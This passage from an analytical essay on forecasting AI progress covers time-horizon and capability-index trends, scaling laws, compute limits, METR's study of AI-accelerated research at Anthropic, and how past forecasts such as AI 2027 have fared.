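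An S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic curve. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting value, then by the time an exponential with the same initial growth rate has multiplied the starting value by *g*, the S-curve has multiplied it by

1,000 × *g*/(*g* + 999)

| Growth on the exponential | Growth on the S-curve | Shortfall |
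|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 times | 1% |
| 100 times | 91 times | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 909 times | 91% |

After hundredfold growth, the S-curve is only 9% below the exponential, while estimates of a time horizon can be off by a factor of two. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling, with one doubling left. METR therefore doesn't try to fit an S-curve. It sees no sign of slowing, and with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

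This weakens the second premise considerably. The data can rule out a ceiling just above the present level, because growth would already have slowed a great deal. They can't rule out a ceiling ten times higher. On a logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the best models have a horizon of 40 hours and the ceiling is 400 hours, growth is now 10% slower than at the start, and a doubling time that began at 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4. Nobody could detect that slowdown with current measurements, yet progress would stop at 400 hours, or about two and a half months of human work.

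### The speed-up around 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using data mostly from 2023 onward. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the early data, checked how well they predicted later results, then added another data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

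| Measure | Sign of a speed-up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index built from WeirdML V2 | No |

On the first three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions. One covered reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the other covered all other models. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It reached the same general conclusions when it included all the main numbered releases from three leading companies instead of only record-setting models, and when it adjusted for how often companies release models.

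WeirdML V2 may be different because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. There may also be too little earlier data to reveal a change.

In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

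The start date of the speed-up is less clear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which ended in December 2025, fitted a line with one bend to 17 record-setting models. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15, and the best estimate for the bend's date was April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ended in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models. The method probably explains the mismatch. It required the two parts of the line to meet, so it could only approximate a sudden jump in September by bending the line earlier. The size of the speed-up was also uncertain, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

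Lewis doubts that the ECI and the time horizon support each other here, because the same measurement flaw could have affected both. The time horizon also has a possible flaw of its own, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which could have exaggerated growth in those years. But the flat stretch can't explain why growth stayed fast once models reached longer tasks, when the best horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about five in November.

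### What a break in the trend supports

The speed-up gives some support to using the faster trend. The line for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models over 21 months. New models fell slightly below it in the summer of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it in November. Extending the line for other models would have predicted a score of about 146 in November 2026, 28 points below the actual record. At the old rate, gaining those 28 points would have taken more than four years.

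But the break is also a case where the third premise failed. A fairly steady trend changed slope, and nothing in the earlier points showed that it would.

The trend may have broken a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

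Public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This fits METR's estimate, but each rate comes from just two models, and Anthropic began the later period 3 points behind GPT-5, so some of its gain was catching up. Epoch AI still describes the record scores across all companies as following a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026.

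We can use these breaks to estimate roughly how long a trend is likely to last. If a break is equally likely in any month, the one clear break in the 44 months from GPT-4's release to November 2026 implies a 15% chance of another within seven months and a 56% chance within three years. If the second break was real, the chances are 27% and about 80%. One or two breaks are very little evidence, but these crude figures suggest that "for a while" should mean months rather than many years.

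Both breaks were speed-ups, but the next one may not be. If a new training method raised the slope in 2024, the slope could fall again when that method stops yielding gains. Extending the acceleration itself is even riskier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether acceleration will compound, which depends on its cause and can't be determined by fitting a curve to past scores.

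### From a working week to a working month

A short projection shows how much depends on these choices. Take the work week that Faisal reports, or 40 hours, as the current 50% horizon. A working year of 2,000 hours gives a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, a month-long horizon would arrive 7.4 months after the update, in mid-2027. At METR's original rate of one doubling every 7 months, it would take 14.4 months and arrive in early 2028.

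The table adds the two other curves described above, and a more distant target of one working year.

| Curve | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last, starting at 3.6 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, now doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | never |

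The shape of the curve has little effect on the projection for the one-month target, where the main uncertainty is the current doubling time. It has a very large effect on the projection for the one-year target, and past data can't establish which shape is right. A projection over two doublings is therefore much safer than one over five or six.

A model with a month-long horizon would succeed on half of the self-contained, month-long tasks in a suite like METR's. That would not mean it could do an employee's job for a month. METR also bases task lengths on how long newcomers take. If an insider works four times as fast, as in the earlier example of the software maintainer, a task that takes the insider a month would take a newcomer four. Reaching such tasks would require two more doublings of the horizon, or another seven months at the faster rate. A higher success rate would also take longer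 to reach. With the slope of 0.84 used earlier, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it would reach 167 hours after about 16 months, compared with 7 for the 50% horizon.

A steadily rising score also does not guarantee that a model has reached the standard an employer needs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index.

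### Selected measures and uncertain end points

One objection is that people choose measures because they rise. A benchmark on which every model scores zero is uninteresting to chart, and designers prefer tasks that models may soon be able to do. Naam adds that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. If we saw only the ten fastest-rising measures out of a hundred, we would overestimate the general rate of progress.

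Such selection can explain a rise before a measure became popular, but not one afterwards. METR published its time horizon chart in March 2025, when the best model on it had a horizon of about an hour. A 40-hour horizon is more than five doublings higher. The test is imperfect, because METR has changed its tasks since then and developers may have trained their models for similar work. Still, the trend continued after METR chose the measure, which is good evidence that the growth didn't come only from picking a measure in hindsight. The objection is stronger against applying the trend to other work, because the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and forecasters have no comparable record for management or teaching.

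Another objection is that projections start from the newest models, which are the hardest to measure, partly because METR had human completion times for only a few of its longest tasks.

Errors in the newest points distort both the starting level and the slope of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to ten models released at even intervals over two years, and finds a current horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the last three horizons are all twice as long as they should be, the correct starting level is about 20 hours and the correct doubling time is 4.3 months. A month-long horizon is then 13 months away instead of 7.

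A longer stretch of data makes the slope less sensitive to the newest points, and ErnestScribbler found that METR's long-run doubling time barely changed under different treatments of the human times. But it also includes years when progress was slower, so starting in 2019 gives a stable rate that may be out of date. Starting in 2024 gives a current rate that depends heavily on a few uncertain models. Publishing both projections with their starting years would at least show readers how much the forecast depends on that choice.

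## The argument from compute, algorithms and AI-assisted research

Forecasters can also reason from the causes of progress instead of extending past scores. AI companies keep using more computing power (compute), better algorithms and more research effort, and these inputs have so far produced more capable models. If the inputs keep growing and keep having this effect, capability will keep rising. This argument is easier to check than an extrapolation because analysts can count the chips sold and the data centres under construction. But it fails if the inputs stop growing or stop producing abilities that people need.

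### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls very regularly as developers use larger models, more text and more compute. Researchers often write the relationship as a power law:

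loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no one can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula left out *E*, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

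| Increase in compute | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

A developer that tripled its training compute every year would need more than 12 years to halve the reducible loss. These returns were poor but predictable, so a company could use small training runs to estimate the loss a much larger one would reach.

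The best way to use the compute was less certain. Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured making models much larger while adding text more slowly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla did better than an earlier model, Gopher, with about the same compute. It had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but learned from more than four times as much text. A scaling law therefore describes one way of training models, and a better method can improve on it.

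Lower loss doesn't directly predict skill at a task, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 on each. If it learns to do every sum perfectly, its average loss falls by only about 0.00002, which is too small to see on a loss chart. A model can also lower its loss by learning the names of more celebrities, without getting any better at sums.

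Scaling laws support the claim that more compute makes models better at predicting text. The further claim that better prediction brings useful skills rests on the observation that scores on many benchmarks have risen as compute has grown. These results are good evidence that skills improve in general, but nobody can use them to predict which skill will appear at which level of loss.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

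Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Longer reasoning uses more compute each time a model answers. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover neither of these uses, because they describe how well a model predicts text.

The compute spent on a new use can temporarily grow much faster than total compute. If a company's total training compute triples each year, and it raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 450-fold. After that, the share can at most double again, so growth must fall back towards threefold a year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. If so, the fast progress that began with reasoning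 models could slow even if total compute keeps growing at the same pace.

Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task it is used on. How much it improves results also varies greatly. For example, GPT-5.5 gained little from it on ActiveVision's picture puzzles.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling roughly every nine months.

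Kwa (2026) estimates that compute is growing threefold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress, this would be equivalent to a seven- to eightfold increase in compute each year with unchanged algorithms. This estimate is rough because GPT-2's loss is a very easy target by current standards, and the algorithmic gains may be larger or smaller for the best models. It also omits improvements in reinforcement learning, which change what a model can do without necessarily improving its predictions of text.

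Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas may help only in large models. A forecaster who expects compute growth to stall therefore shouldn't assume that algorithms will keep improving 2.5-fold a year.

### Growth in compute and its limits

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity of all chips sold to date to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI attributes that growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow.

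The inputs are still growing, but one of the most important is growing much more slowly than before. Growth in measured capability didn't slow with it. This may be partly because companies need time to install chips and train models on them, which delays the effect. Algorithms and reinforcement learning may also have compensated for the slowdown.

Electrical power could limit growth next. Epoch AI estimates that, as of September 2026, the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, drew 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. The 1.4 is only illustrative, but chips would have to become 2.5 times as efficient every year to keep power demand flat.

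Chips may already be scarce. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute might be rising, as we would expect if better algorithms are increasing the usefulness of each chip faster than manufacturers can increase the supply. A higher price would indicate that AI systems are valuable, but it would also slow their growth.

Data mainly limits training on human writing. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much text, and people don't write good text that fast. Cunningham and colleagues say a shortage of high-quality data could be a bottleneck, but they also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage where a program can check a model's attempts. Lack of data might therefore slow progress in management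 or teaching long before it slows progress in mathematics.

The cost per task matters because some of companies' recent gains have come from spending more. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. If the true cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, each such researcher costs about $190,000 over 250 working days. Three more doublings would raise that to $1.5 million a year. Some research may be worth that much, and prices may fall, but spending can't double every five weeks for long.

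All this growth depends on investors, who became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank of England warned that stress could spread from one part of AI finance to others.

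A fall in share prices can make new chips harder to finance, but it leaves the chips already in data centres in place. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stay flat, total computing power still grows about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. A financial squeeze would therefore be more likely to slow AI progress gradually than to stop it at once. Forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on chips that companies already have or have ordered, while those for 2030 depend on investment that nobody has yet committed.

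### METR's investigation at Anthropic

If AI systems can do AI research, the third input could grow without the companies hiring more people. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

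METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

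When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also warns that the benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated and that the results may not carry over to less clearly defined work.

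METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, some employees estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times, but METR gave those polls little weight. Caution seems right, because the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down.

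Anthropic's output of code provides a partial check. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher's output then rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. But research also needs compute. Using a formula he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates

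research speed = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, 2.83 times the researcher output makes research 1.77 times as fast.

If progress has doubled, a 1.77-fold speed-up from AI would explain about three-quarters of the increase, close to METR's guess. The agreement isn't strong evidence, since the two calculations use different baseline years and Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. AI may also write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the rise in researcher output is lower, about 2.5 times.

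The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't fully check METR's conclusion and have to rely on its judgment. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is a plausible reason. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. It also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them towards finding it.

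### Other explanations for the speed-up

A one-time jump could look like faster growth. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above the models before them, and a trend line drawn across a sudden jump is steeper than the trend before or after it. Mowshowitz thinks a one-time jump could explain the results from public models alone, but not the results once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because those continued to improve quickly.

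There could also have been both a jump and faster growth. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the data fitted well if growth afterwards was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. Someone who extends METR's line would expect about 28 points in the next year, and someone who accepts the jump would expect about 25. Both expect much more than 15, so the dispute matters less for short forecasts than it might seem.

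In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic has simply caught up with an older advance. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did not speed up similarly until late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, for the same reason, and the rate at which record scores improve across all companies has not doubled twice.

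This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies and METR's view that AI was not the only cause of the gains in late 2025. If Anthropic has merely adopted a better training method, its growth should settle at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, growth should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, and other companies with similar agents should speed up too. Another year of scores would help show which explanation is right.

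Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but thinks METR overstates how much. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If researcher output and experimental compute both double, research becomes twice as fast by the formula above. Doubling researcher output alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast, which is less than half of the increase. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experimental compute is a separate input.

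Whether the extra experiments count as an effect of AI depends partly on definition, since the company might not have paid for them without better assistants, but the distinction matters for forecasts. Progress could stay fast even if Anthropic's budget stopped growing, provided AI alone caused most of the speed-up. If more than half came from experimental compute, a shortage of chips or money would remove much of the speed-up. Hiring matters in the same way, and dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it as a cause.

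### What AI-assisted research needs to sustain growth

AI assistance speeds up research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the first effect outweighs the second. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or compute if

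*s* + *c* × *r* > 1

Here *s* is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the pace of finding better ones, which is small when ideas become harder to find. *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and *r* is the effect of capability on the pace of research. If *s* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Algorithms that are 1% better then lead to 0.8% more improvement per month, so the percentage growth rate falls. If stronger assistants raised *r* to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and the growth rate would rise.

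Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase, compared with a fourfold increase at 15%. The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and such reports have been unreliable before. But Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the effect has grown recently, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

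Progress could continue below the threshold, but it would need a continuing supply of something other than better AI, such as more compute. By Kwa's formula, tripling compute each year multiplies the combined research input by about 1.6 a year, even if researchers become no more productive. Limits on power, chips and money matter most in this case, because compute has to keep growing to make up for problems getting harder.

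Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition using a number like the reproduction number for infections. This number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by how much harder further research has become. For example, if an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain reaches the next model and the next step is 8% harder, the number is 6/8, or 0.75. Because this is below 1, the effect of the improvement fades from one generation to the next. It would grow if the number were above 1.

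Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the process can sustain itself. A company with a lot of compute can advance quickly even if its number is below 1, and a company just above 1 may seem to progress at an ordinary pace for some time. METR's 1.9-fold estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic is above or below 1. Burtsev adds that companies learn from one another, so the industry as a whole could be above 1 even if no single company is. The number can also fall back below 1 as problems get harder, which would end a period of acceleration even without an outside limit.

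The time needed to develop each new model also limits how fast AI can improve. If each generation multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.5 and takes six months to develop, that effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many agents work on the research.

Human judgment may be a tighter limit. If half of a ten-week project is coding and AI does the coding instantly, the project still takes five weeks. To shorten it further, AI would have to help choose experiments and interpret results, the kind of work METR found models do worst. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

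Cunningham and colleagues list the measurements that would help most: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic gave METR access to some such data, so companies can evidently collect it. If they published even approximate figures each year, outsiders could estimate whether the effect of each extra index point is rising from 9% towards 15%.

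## How trend-based forecasts have fared

People have been forecasting AI progress for years, some by extending past trends and others by reasoning from compute and research effort. Many of the dates they named have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened. But forecasters can look too cautious or too bold depending on which forecasts we score, and when.

### How to score a forecast

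A forecast needs a date and a question that everyone will later answer the same way. "AI will soon transform mathematics" has neither. "The best model will score at least 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026" is much better, but it should specify whose measurement counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25% on that benchmark in OpenAI's own tests, but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's.

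The forecaster also has to state a probability or a range. A common way to score a probability is to penalize it by the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who said 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty over many questions did best.

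An 80% range should contain the right answer about 80% of the time. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the actual value, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. Overconfidence can be visible before the answer is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% ranges on a question about programming contests, and the ranges were so narrow that no possible answer fell within more than half of them.

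The last step is to check whether the forecast was more accurate than a simple baseline, usually an extension of the past trend. For quantities that grow exponentially, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. If the actual value is 40 hours, forecasts of 10 and 160 hours are both off by two doublings.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the general public, Todd himself and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they scale up recent revenue to a full year.

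| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
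| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath scores was higher than most, but models passed it a year early. By September 2026, they had almost reached the 97% he expected for 2030.

Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

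Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Todd calls company leaders slightly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

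Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

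The timing of the review makes the forecasts look somewhat more conservative than they were. Todd published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts had more than two months left to run. A rising quantity can pass a forecast before its due date and prove it too low, but a forecast can't be proved too high until that date. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may well be too high, but it doesn't yet count as a miss. The review's timing doesn't account for the FrontierMath forecast, which was already too low at the end of 2025.

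### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose 24 hours as the median, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and now guessed over 100 hours. METR's estimate alone was weak grounds for such a large change, because its confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contained Cotra's entire January range. But Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably, and ten months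 of the year remained.

We can compare both forecasts with simple extrapolations. The first three rows below start from METR's 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and apply the yearly growth rates that METR published in January 2026.

| Basis | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 (3.6 times a year) | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 (6.9 times a year) | 37 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (17 times a year) | 90 hours |
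| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

Compared with a horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, and the long-run trend was too low by about one doubling. The March guess now looks too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the current rate. Both conclusions could change, because models newer than GPT-6 Astra may have longer horizons and measurements at this length are still imprecise.

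In the same post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defended a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development during 2026. If the year ends without it, the squared-error penalty is only 0.01. That single outcome can't show whether 10% was sensible or ten times too high.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of fast AI progress. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario includes many dated numbers, so it can be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75% as more data came in, and an August 2026 review put it at 70% to 90%.

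The scenario's forecast for coding benchmarks was one of its clearest misses. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $18 billion in annualised revenue, compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI.

The overall percentage depends on which measures go into it. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was 17% of what they had predicted. The objection is serious because the scenario's later events depend on that speed-up.

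The time horizon forecast was also hard to grade because its published curve differed from the underlying model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and *tdko's shortform* called this strong evidence against the scenario's published curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model, which GPT-5 did not strongly contradict. The curve also contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo later calculated that progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104% as fast as a central path from the model. Readers could only have held the forecasters to the published curve, which is a good reason to score that one.

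Progress slower than the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't show that its authors' forecasts were too early. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating it as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that events should move more slowly about four times in five.

Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated the pace of AI progress and then underestimated it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next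 two years.

At that rate, starting from METR's later estimate of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, the horizon would have reached about 23 hours by November 2026. The reported 40 hours implies a doubling about every 130 days. Greenblatt moved back towards expecting faster progress in a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated about 20 times.

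Bold public predictions have a worse record. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, so a list of such predictions can't show where forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

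### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 revision

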